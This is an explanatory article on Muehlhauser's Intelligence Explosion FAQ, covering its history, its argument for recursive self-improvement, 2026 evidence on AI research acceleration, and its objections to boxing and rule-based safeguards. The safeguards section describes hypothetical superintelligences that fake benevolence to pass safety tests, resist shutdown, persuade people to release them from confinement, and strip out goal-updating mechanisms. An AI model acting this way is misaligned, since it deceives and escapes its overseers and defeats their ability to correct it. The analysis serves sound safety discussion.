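# Luke Muehlhauser's Intelligence Explosion FAQ

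## What was the Intelligence Explosion FAQ, and why was it written?

The Intelligence Explosion FAQ is a web page of questions and answers about the prospect that machines will become far more intelligent than people. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it in 2011, under the title Singularity FAQ, for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The later version has 22 questions in four parts: what an intelligence explosion is, how likely one is, what would follow from it, and how people might build an AI that stayed safe through it. Most answers are a few paragraphs long, and the FAQ lists 62 references.

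The FAQ's central idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

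Muehlhauser uses the phrase for the same feedback loop, which ends in a superintelligence. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He admits that "much" and "practically" are vague. Friendly AI, the Institute's own term, loosely means any AI whose effect on humanity is good, but the Institute cared about the harder problem of designing an AI that would remain safe and friendly after an intelligence explosion.

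### Muehlhauser and the Institute in 2011

In September 2011 the Institute had eight full-time staff, at a total cost of $368,000 a year. These figures come from an interview in which MIRI (2011) introduced Muehlhauser as a new research fellow, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky (the Institute's co-founder), Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. Besides research, the Institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught courses in rationality, meaning how to form truer beliefs and make better decisions. Many of its supporters came from LessWrong, a group blog on rationality that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays. According to February 2011 notes on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, while Salamon and Shulman were trying to place the group's ideas in academic venues.

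Muehlhauser came to the subject as a popular writer. He had grown up an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, where he enjoyed putting philosophers' papers into readable English. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of a later ebook, he recalls finding Good's paragraph through LessWrong around mid-2010. It "ran me over like a train", he writes. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, accepted the conclusion as likely, and spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written.

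In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Muehlhauser says he didn't think he was special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow until Louie Helm, a past fellow, talked him into it over Skype. He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011. The Institute hired him as a research fellow on 1 September and made him executive director in November, within nine months of his first contact with it.

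Muehlhauser wrote the FAQ during his unpaid months as a visiting fellow. In the September interview, he lists it among the things he did in that role, along with teaching at a rationality camp and leading work on the Institute's strategic plan. The FAQ was already online by 7 August 2011, when the Institute announced another of his websites, because his post about the new site refers to it. It therefore first appeared between April and early August 2011, though the exact day is uncertain.

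### Three works that are easy to confuse

That other website was IntelligenceExplosion.com. Its name causes some confusion, because the FAQ was never hosted there but on the Institute's own site. IntelligenceExplosion.com began as a "landing page" for people new to the idea, with a short primer and a bibliography. In *IntelligenceExplosion.com* (2011), his LessWrong post introducing the site, Muehlhauser says he modeled it on Bostrom's landing pages for anthropics (reasoning about one's own place among possible observers), the simulation argument and existential risk. He also borrowed Bostrom's stylesheet. In its announcement, MIRI's *New Intelligence Explosion Website*, the Institute offered the page to "laymen and researchers alike".

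Later in 2011, Muehlhauser began a series of essays called "Facing the Singularity", which became the ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* in 2013. The ebook now occupies IntelligenceExplosion.com, so 2011 links to the landing page lead to a different work. It is a more personal and slower introduction than the FAQ. Muehlhauser starts with his loss of faith and spends several chapters on human irrationality, and the chapter called "Intelligence Explosion" is the thirteenth of fifteen, whereas the FAQ covers that subject in its first question.

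Muehlhauser made yet another landing page, Friendly-AI.com, which had a short FAQ of its own.

### How the text changed

A blogger copied out the opening of the 2011 text in Skeptical Science's *Singularity 101*, which makes a comparison with the later one possible. (The blog is unrelated to the climate website of almost the same name.) Muehlhauser's first question in 2011 was "What is the Singularity?", and his answer separated three meanings of the word:

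- **Intelligence explosion.** Machines smarter than people are also better at building smarter machines, and the loop could end in superintelligence.
- **Event horizon.** All progress so far has come from human brains. Once new kinds of mind take over the work, people can no longer predict what will happen.
- **Accelerating change.** Technological progress feeds on itself, and so comes faster than the steady pace people tend to expect.

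The division comes from Yudkowsky's (2007) essay on three "schools" of Singularity thought. Yudkowsky held that the schools' core claims support one another but that their strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to forecast 2099 has to deny both that the future becomes unpredictable once machines outthink people and that progress would speed up at that point. Muehlhauser noted in 2011 that the three ideas might support or contradict each other, and focused on the first.

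The later text drops the other two meanings, and "Singularity" now appears mainly in the titles of works for further reading. The page opens with Good's paragraph and some examples of machines overtaking people, then explains the feedback loop. In 2011 Muehlhauser wrote that the loop could produce a superintelligence "before losing steam", which acknowledged that it would run down. The later version omits that qualification, and the machine "quickly" becomes vastly more intelligent than any human. The 2011 wording was more careful about how far the process might go.

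The FAQ probably got its new title when the Institute changed its name. A speaker's biography, the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, describes him as executive director of the Singularity Institute and lists "a Singularity FAQ", so the old title was still in use after November 2011. He calls it the "Intelligence Explosion FAQ" in the September 2011 interview, but that is weak evidence for an earlier change because someone evidently updated the wording later. In the same text, he and his interviewer talk about the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name nobody used until 2013.

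Changing the title created a mismatch between the question about dates and its answer. In 2011, a reader had complained that the answer mixed forecasts of different things, since what the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected by 2045 bore little resemblance to what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser agreed and revised the answer. But the question now reads "When will an intelligence explosion happen?", and the list beneath it includes forecasts of human-level AI and, in one case, of a merger between human and artificial intelligence, neither of which is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

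A notice at the foot of the page dates its contents to 2013 and warns that the Institute and Muehlhauser may no longer hold the opinions in it. The page was last modified in November 2015, the year Muehlhauser stopped serving as director. Large parts of the text, however, are best read as a 2011 document with some later revisions. The reference list, for example, lists a survey of expert forecasts by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel as "forthcoming", though a bibliography that Muehlhauser compiled for another project already cited it as a 2011 journal article.

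### What the page was for

In March 2011, before he joined, Muehlhauser had urged the Institute to publish in mainstream journals. One reason was that staff would spend less time answering the same questions if they could point to "short, well-referenced responses". He changed his mind within weeks of arriving. He concluded that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and Bostrom's online drafts than read the journals, and that journal publication meant long delays and dozens of hours of polishing. He was discussing papers both times and did not mention the FAQ, but a web page of brief answers with scholarly references is close to what one would expect from someone who held both opinions.

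Each answer in the FAQ had its own web address so that a supporter in the middle of an argument could send a newcomer straight to the relevant one, such as the answer on keeping an AI in a box. When Muehlhauser announced the page on LessWrong in *Singularity FAQ* (2011), he defended its repetitions on the ground that not everybody would read it from start to finish.

That post also opened the text to public correction. Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the site, wrote that his "nitpick detector" went off at every other sentence, and listed his corrections. The page still reflects several of them. It now says that an AI designed to minimise suffering "might" simply kill all humans, where Muehlhauser had written "would", and that Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for giving an AI its values, solves "at least two" problems rather than "two". Nesov's more fundamental objection was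 that designers decide an AI's goals and so shouldn't be "predicting" them. Muehlhauser changed one sentence in response but otherwise disagreed, replying that with many kinds of AI the designer has no way to write the goals in explicitly.

Another reader thought the FAQ was "a few inferential leaps past many plausible readers". The reader's example was whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain as a computer program. Muehlhauser had written that such a copy might run a million times faster than the original, and the reader doubted that most people knew this was physically possible. Muehlhauser answered that surely people knew a calculator does sums faster than they do. The reader replied that running the equivalent of neurons at higher speed was a further step. Muehlhauser then added a parenthetical note that "computer circuits communicate much faster than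 neurons do".

The change fixed only a small part of a larger problem. The same reader had wanted an explanation of why computers still lagged at tasks such as vision, but the page never got one. It also still mentions "Nozick's experience machines" without explaining that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined machines that give their users any experience they like. Nesov had flagged the phrase, and Muehlhauser replied that he had supplied a link. A LessWrong regular would have followed the page well enough, but the outsiders it was written for had to look some things up.

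The FAQ's short answers also addressed objections only in part. The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz was among the page's critics. One defender on LessWrong conceded that the FAQ did not fully answer sceptics, but said it was meant to give "short answers to common questions" while the Institute made its full case in research papers.

From late 2011, Muehlhauser and a few others worked on something in between, a large FAQ on Friendly AI with longer answers, and posted sections on LessWrong. One commenter complained that Muehlhauser's *FAI FAQ draft*, on the meaning of "Singularity", ignored the obvious counterarguments, such as that each gain in intelligence might be much harder to achieve than the last. Another thought counterarguments didn't belong in an FAQ, which was supposed to explain and define. The draft also credited the "event horizon" image to a 1993 article by the novelist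 Vernor Vinge, but a reader found that the phrase wasn't in the article. Wikipedia did credit Vinge with a black-hole analogy, but its source was a Singularity Institute page that cited nothing.

The FAQ reuses part of the draft of the longer project. Its opening, which describes machines overtaking people, from a theorem-proving program in 1956 to IBM's victory at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, matches a passage in the earlier draft almost word for word.

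### The turn away from outreach

By then the Institute was losing interest in introductory material. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the community was now large enough to supply researchers if the Institute could afford to hire them. Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, took over the Summit, and as part of the deal the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. The Institute became MIRI on 30 January 2013, and its *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

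MIRI (2013) gave its reasons that April, when it published its strategy for the year. It was not sure that more outreach would do much good, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with a prestige that MIRI lacked. More explanatory writing also seemed a poor use of its effort, since Bostrom's book on superintelligence was on the way. MIRI planned to focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI instead. It was still cutting back its outreach a year later, according to *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014). The FAQ stayed online, but maintaining it no longer fitted MIRI's priorities.

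### Readers and successors

There is little evidence about who read the page. Muehlhauser mentioned it when he introduced himself to a Reddit forum on the future, and the Computer History Museum's biography lists it first among his works. The Skeptical Science post is a rare outside view. The blogger introduced the Singularity as "the nerd rapture", found parts of the FAQ closer to science fiction than to science, and asked whether any data supported it, but admitted some sympathy. MIRI's 2013 strategy mentions "thousands" of people who read its succinct explanations after finding its website, but that figure refers to its explanatory papers, not the FAQ.

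Other people took over the job of introducing the subject. In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a *Superintelligence FAQ*, which covers much of the same ground in a chattier style. AISafety.info, a project started by the video maker Robert Miles, has taken the format further. Volunteers write and revise a large collection of linked answers, so the text does not depend on one author's free time. Its subject is now called alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend. The entry *What are the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion, and a hard takeoff?* is there mostly to tell newcomers that people have used the word "singularity" inconsistently and that the alignment community has largely stopped using it.

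## How does the FAQ argue that an intelligence explosion could happen?

Muehlhauser states the argument in the first answer of the FAQ and spends the second part defending pieces of it. For this he needs a sense of "intelligence" that fits machines as well as people, and he takes one from the AI researcher Shane Legg: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Whether the machine is conscious, or thinks in anything like a human way, doesn't enter into it. Broken into steps, the argument goes as follows:

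1. Computers overtake people at new skills every year.
2. People may one day build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.
3. That machine could improve its own intelligence faster than people could, and each improvement would make it better at improving itself.
4. The process could repeat until the machine is vastly more intelligent than any human.

Muehlhauser argues only that an intelligence explosion is possible. He writes that it "may" or "could" happen, whereas Good had written that it would "unquestionably" follow. The title of the second part is a question about how likely the explosion is, but the only probabilities in that part are other people's estimates.

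Step 1 gives step 2 limited support. A program that beats the world chess champion, for example, can't design a better chess program. Muehlhauser's most relevant example is Adam, a robot that used knowledge about yeast supplied by researchers to propose and test its own hypotheses. He admits that computers "remain far short of human intelligence" and points instead to the growing supply of hardware, data, neuroscience and AI theory. Still, step 2 only requires the machine to be better than people at designing AI, not at everything.

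### The routes, and a slip in the arithmetic

Muehlhauser lists several ways to reach step 2, so the argument doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers might imitate the brain, using neural networks or evolutionary algorithms to build dozens of components and then joining them. They might approximate a formal model of perfect intelligence, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, since running AIXI itself would take more computing power than all the matter in the universe could provide. Or they might build a "seed AI", which starts below human level and improves itself. His example of a self-improving program is Eurisko, which worked only in a limited domain.

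People could also improve themselves. Scientists had already given mice better memories by making a gene called NR2B more active, and brain-computer interfaces had restored partial sight and hearing. Muehlhauser expects such enhancements to make an intelligence explosion happen sooner, because smarter researchers would solve the hard problems of AI faster.

Whole brain emulation needs only a good enough copy of a brain, not a theory of intelligence. Muehlhauser says that a copy running at a million times normal speed could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. That is too high by a factor of about a thousand. At that speed, the copy would do 11.6 days of thinking in one second, and 31 years would take a speed-up of about a billion. He may have reversed the calculation, because at a million times normal speed a year of thought takes about 31 seconds.

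The corrected figure is still enormous, so the error does little to weaken his point. But Muehlhauser acknowledges that a faster mind is not the same as a smarter one. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, likewise separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Speed supports the argument only if a faster researcher reaches the next improvement sooner, which depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments.

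### From self-improvement to explosion

Most of the difficulty lies in step 4. A machine that can improve itself might do so a few times and then stall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first round of self-improvement brings a gain of 1, and that every later round brings r times the gain of the round before. After n rounds the total gain is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

If r is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If r is exactly 1, the total is 10 after ten rounds. If r is 1.2, the total is about 26 after ten rounds and about 187 after twenty. The machine gets smarter every round in all three cases, so the fourth step can be false even if the first three are true.

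Real progress would be messier. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and r could start above 1 and then fall as the easy improvements ran out, so the machine's intelligence would rise steeply and then level off. The value of r also doesn't determine how long the rounds take. Ten rounds might take a week or a century, and only the week would look like an explosion to the people living through it.

Muehlhauser never argues for a value of r. He writes that each improvement would make the machine "even more skilled" at improving itself, but that could be true even with an r of 0.5, if the difficulty of finding the next improvement grows more than the machine's skill does.

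The Institute had longer treatments under way. In an extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) proposed to set out which assumptions would make an explosion plausible and what evidence supported them. This grew into Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recommends the 2012 paper as a compact overview and for its replies to people who think an explosion is impossible in principle. He writes that the open question is quantitative, namely whether an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to keep going. He calls this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and notes that hardly anyone had tried to model it.

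Yudkowsky introduces the problem with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number there was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. In Chicago k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, a pace that depended on a small share of neutrons arriving late. Had k been 1.0006 without the latecomers, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. He doesn't offer this as evidence about AI, but it does show why the return on each round and the length of a round both matter. He then sketches three possibilities:

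- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so work w yields a gain of only log(w), and reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the figure rises from 6.908 to 6.915 and then barely moves.
- **Combustion (k just above 1).** The world economy has long grown at a roughly exponential rate, and AI raises that rate gradually. No single machine matters much beside billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
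- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** Evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each advance from early hominids to modern humans. People have also never been able to spend the proceeds of their discoveries on bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

Yudkowsky defends the third view at length, but he treats the question as open and asks all sides to state their growth curves precisely enough that past observations could refute them. Muehlhauser had discussed the same question in one sentence.

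The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence points the other way. In a summary of Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", Harris gives the example of Moore's law. The chip industry kept it going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending more and more money and employing more and more people, and by one estimate research productivity fell eighteen-fold. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He objects that Chalmers's evidence, such as how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person, shows at best that this holds at some points on the scale, while the argument needs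 it to hold all the way up.

A commenter on the summary replied that standard economic models can produce accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can do most kinds of work and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. The growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers r, but adding workers raises it. Thorstad's examples are a good reason not to assume that r stays above 1, but they can't determine its value for machines because they come from a period when all researchers were human.

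### Swartz's complaint

In question 2.9 of the FAQ, "Might an intelligence explosion never occur?", Muehlhauser responds to two philosophical objections. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could match human thinking, and he replies that the AI needn't be a classical computer. John Searle and Ned Block argued that certain machines would lack a mind, and he replies that the machine only has to solve problems. He adds that others expect hidden obstacles to slow or stop progress, but he doesn't answer them. He then notes that a catastrophe or a global dictatorship might prevent an intelligence explosion.

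In a 2012 LessWrong post, Aaron Swartz used this answer as an example of people failing to question themselves. He contrasted the Institute with GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and complained that the FAQ dismissed a couple of objections "in a cursory paragraph". A defender referred him to the Institute's research papers, including "Evidence and Import", but added that the Institute could never match GiveWell's evidence because it was predicting an abrupt change. Another commenter thought an organisation's FAQ was no place to argue against its own conclusions. A third disagreed, saying that long answers do no harm because readers can click on the questions that interest them.

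The most specific criticism came from a commenter who couldn't find a category in the answer for two ordinary doubts: that people may never be clever enough to build such an AI, and that computers able to model a brain may be too slow and expensive. The commenter later accepted that the fault lay in the entry, not in the Institute's thinking. Swartz asked for an example that wouldn't provoke such an emotional reaction, then thought of one himself. The present version of *Self-skepticism* (Swartz, 2012) compares a medical research group with a conservative think tank and doesn't mention the Institute, so some later readers wondered what the comments were about.

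Swartz had a point. The replies to Searle and Block are short but adequate, because Legg's definition leaves consciousness out. The reply to Dreyfus and Penrose still allows for an explosion, though it might be a very long way off if Penrose were right that the brain relies on poorly understood physics. But the defence that an FAQ has to be brief doesn't explain why this one gave no reply to the hidden obstacles, or why its answer left out the simplest objection to step 4, that each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

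Muehlhauser knew of objections like these. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list he had posted on LessWrong by March 2012, quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins and Hanson. Hawkins thought that machines designing faster machines would speed up progress for a while and then run into limits. Muehlhauser replied that the physical limits are high enough for a machine to "transform the solar system". Hanson compared minds to cities, which improve through many small changes rather than one grand theory. Muehlhauser replied that an AI that can be copied and sped up could improve itself in thousands of small ways at once. His reply to Hawkins addresses how high the limits are, but not how hard progress gets on the way to them. Even so, the exchange is closer to the real dispute than anything in answer 2.9, and it would have fitted into a few lines of the FAQ.

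### The forecasts

Answer 2.8 collects forecasts from twelve people and groups. The table sorts them by what each one predicts.

| Event | Forecaster | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI or beyond | Ray Kurzweil | by 2030 |
| | Hans Moravec, roboticist | "well before 2050" |
| | Survey of 26 technology writers, 2005 | median 2085 |
| | Oxford conference, 2011 | 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 (medians) |
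| | AI@50 conference, 2006 | never, according to 41% |
| Transformation of human abilities | Ray Kurzweil | by 2045 |
| Merger of human and artificial intelligence | Justin Rattner, Intel | by 2048 |
| Superintelligence, given massive new funding | AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 50% by 2045, 90% by 2100 (medians) |
| Intelligence explosion | Eliezer Yudkowsky | by 2060 |
| | David Chalmers | more than 50% by 2100 |
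| | Michael Nielsen, physicist | 0.2% to about 70% by 2100 |
| | Rodney Brooks and Douglas Hofstadter | possible, but probably not this century |

The entries look odd when read as a single list. The AGI-09 group expected superintelligence five years earlier than the Oxford group expected human-level AI, because the two conferences drew different people and only one group was told to imagine a huge increase in funding. Muehlhauser does warn that AGI-09 attendees were likely to think advanced AI was near.

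He also misreports Nielsen (2011), who was describing the range of views a reasonable person could hold, not giving his own estimate. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen multiplies three probabilities. He allows 10% to 90% for human-level AI within a hundred years, 10% to 90% for rapid self-improvement if that happens, and 20% to 90% for a transformed world if both happen. The product runs from 0.2% to just over 70%. Nielsen considers both ends extreme and puts a moderate person between about 1% and 50%. The FAQ's definition of an intelligence explosion doesn't include a transformed world, and without that factor his outer range would be 1% to 81%.

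### Evidence from 2026

Much of this can now be compared with measurements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

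Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that this guess was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours). The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

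Designing AI also takes judgement, which the models are worse at. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to devise new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration it finds since 2024 may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. Step 2 has therefore come true for much of the programming in AI research, but not yet for choosing what to work on.

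The most direct evidence on step 3 comes from Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's researchers studied its internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck ahead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these findings and quotes an extrapolation in which Claude, Anthropic's model, leads the company's research by mid-2027. If that extrapolation is right, most of the dates in the FAQ's table are decades too late.

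Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic's speedup may also have a less dramatic explanation, a one-time gain that OpenAI had earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025.

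There is a similar dispute over pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models many of their practical skills. Broader capability indices show no such break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet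 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Either a working feedback loop or a backlog of delayed work would produce a sudden drop in loss.

Step 4 remains uncertain despite this evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now considers the first stage much stronger than he used to, and the third slightly stronger. He is less sure of the second, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage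 could still come later.

r stays above 1 only if the three stages together return more in each round than in the last, and we can't tell from one jump in speed whether they will. Davidson thinks it "could go either way". Even if progress didn't keep accelerating, he expects automating AI research to make it two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

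## Why does the FAQ say that simple safeguards would fail?

In parts 3 and 4 of the FAQ, Muehlhauser assumes an intelligence explosion and considers what a superintelligence would do to the people who built it. He writes that it might cure diseases, end food shortages and help prevent nuclear war if it had the right motivations. But he thinks these are hard to build in, and that a machine without them would be too powerful to stop.

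Muehlhauser first argues that intelligence is a source of power. It may be no match for a gun or a rich man, but it produced both guns and money. This argument compares species rather than individuals, since no single genius built the modern economy. To extend it to an individual, Muehlhauser lists what a superintelligence could do alone: break into computer networks, use them to gain more computing power, invent nanotechnology and manipulate people, all faster than anyone could respond.

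A superintelligence's goals wouldn't have to resemble ours. Human minds are "a tiny dot in the vast space of all possible mind designs", and only a copied human brain could be expected to share human motives. Muehlhauser does expect almost any superintelligence to have certain instrumental goals, which help it achieve its other goals. Following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, he says it would try to improve itself, reason well, keep its original goals, acquire resources and protect itself. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Such a machine could harm people without hating them because, in Yudkowsky's words, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". While it was still weak, it might also do best by faking benevolence, which would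 make safety tests hard to trust.

Muehlhauser then names two features of a superintelligence that he thinks defeat the usual safeguards. "Superpower" means that it would reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. "Literalness" means that it would act on the mechanisms its designers built, not on what they hoped those mechanisms would do. One of his sources for literalness, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), describes a device that produces any outcome its user specifies. The user wants to save their mother from a burning building and asks for her to be far from its centre, which an explosion could achieve. The device also has a regret button and avoids any future in which someone presses it, but this doesn't protect the user, because a burning beam falls on them as they reach for the button.

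### Boxes, rules and jars

Muehlhauser first rejects confining the machine to a box, where it could answer questions but would have no internet access or motors. He expects its owners to connect it anyway, because that would make it more useful. The machine might also persuade someone to release it. He mentions discouraging "preliminary experiments" in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. Finally, other laboratories would be "only weeks or decades away" from a superintelligence of their own, and nobody could contain them all. The range matters because a box that held for decades would leave time to find a better safeguard.

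The next suggested safeguard is to give the machine rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obeyed three laws, the first of which forbade harming people, but his stories mostly showed how such laws go wrong. Muehlhauser thinks a filter that cancels harmful actions would fail because it pits human designers against a superintelligence, which would treat the filter as an obstacle. Putting the rule inside the machine's goal avoids this problem, since the machine would have no motive to remove it, but then the designers have to define harm. If they define it as pain, the machine could rewire people to feel none. If they list forbidden actions, the list will never be long enough. Muehlhauser compares such a list to a cake recipe that tells you only what to leave out.

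Telling the machine to make people happy has the same problem. It might be easier to rewire people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to build a utopia for people as they are. According to the neuroscience he cites, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain spots in the brain add to a sensation. A machine that controlled those spots could make any experience pleasurable, including sitting in a jar.

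In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain why rewiring might be easier. People's preferences are inconsistent, and satisfying one person often means disappointing another. If everyone wanted only to lie on the ground, both problems would disappear. But a footnote limits their argument to future machines with a utility function, a formula that scores every state of the world. They exclude the reinforcement learners of their own day, whose only goal was reward. The FAQ doesn't include this limit, so a reader could easily take the jar example as a forecast about any kind of AI.

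### The dispute over desires

Muehlhauser dismisses one more definition of harm in a single sentence. If harm means thwarting human desires, the machine "could rewire human desires". A LessWrong reader objected that people also want to keep the desires they have, so rewiring them would break the rule. Another commenter replied that the rule could mean three things:

- **Later desires.** The machine judges each possible future by what the people in it would want. It can then change people so that they are easy to please. They may object now, but they won't afterwards.
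- **Frozen desires.** The machine records what people want on the day it starts and judges every future by that. If they change their minds, it makes no difference.
- **Updated desires.** The machine keeps checking what people want and changes its goal to match.

The commenter argued that a machine designed to update its goals as people's desires change would instead freeze them at today's desires. Suppose people want parks today and will want concert halls in ten years. By today's desires, a future full of parks scores 10 and a future full of concert halls scores 4. The machine will end up building the halls if it keeps its updating mechanism, and parks if it removes the mechanism. It makes this decision by today's desires, so it removes the mechanism, and the instrumental goal of keeping its original goals works against the designers.

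The objector answered that the machine only had to avoid thwarting desires, which is less demanding than satisfying them all. Freezing people's desires would also thwart anyone who wanted to stay free to change their mind. The commenter replied that the machine would then have a motive to influence those people's decisions, perhaps through very persuasive conversation or by choosing which philosophers they met.

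The objector was right about Muehlhauser's sentence, because rewiring people satisfies the rule only if their later desires are the ones that count. The commenter's argument is better than the FAQ's, but it also has a gap. A machine might treat people's current desires only as evidence of what they will want later. It would then have no reason to stop checking, but it would still have a motive to influence those later desires.

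### Learning values from examples

Even if nobody can write human values down, a machine might be able to learn them. Human judges would rate thousands of actions, laws and character traits, and the machine would work out the principles behind the ratings. Muehlhauser objects that judges disagree, and that today's cases may be a poor guide to a world that a superintelligence has reshaped. The machine might also learn the wrong principle. He tells of researchers who took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks and 100 of trees. A program trained on half of each set sorted the other half perfectly but did badly on new photos. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the tree photos on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather.

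There is no good reason to think this story is true. Muehlhauser calls it a "parable", gives no names or dates, and cites only a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky. Vladimir Nesov, who had sent him many other corrections, complained that it described a textbook mistake that practitioners routinely fix, and so was a poor illustration of a fundamental problem. Muehlhauser replied that nobody had solved the problem yet. Even as fiction, the story is useful because it shows that a test can't reveal a flaw in the training photos if the photos held back for the test have the same flaw.

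Muehlhauser concludes that designers need a model of how people arrive at moral judgements, and he presents CEV as a proposal of this kind. Yudkowsky meant it to solve two problems. First, human values are fragile, so leaving out even a minor one could ruin the future. A machine that placed no value on novelty might find the best thing it could and fill the solar system with copies of it. Second, values are specific to a time and place. If the ancient Greeks had given a superintelligence their most progressive morals, the result would have been horrifying, and our own morals may be no more final than theirs.

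Under CEV, a first AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. It would use the points where people's wishes converged to set the superintelligence's goals. Muehlhauser mentions doubts that humanity's wishes would converge and that any method could guarantee success. He doesn't mention that someone would also have to tell the first AI exactly what "knew more" means, and that it would take this instruction as literally as any other.

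CEV began as a plan, but people now also use it to compare minds. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote that choosing between the CEV of the model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be "a pretty close call".

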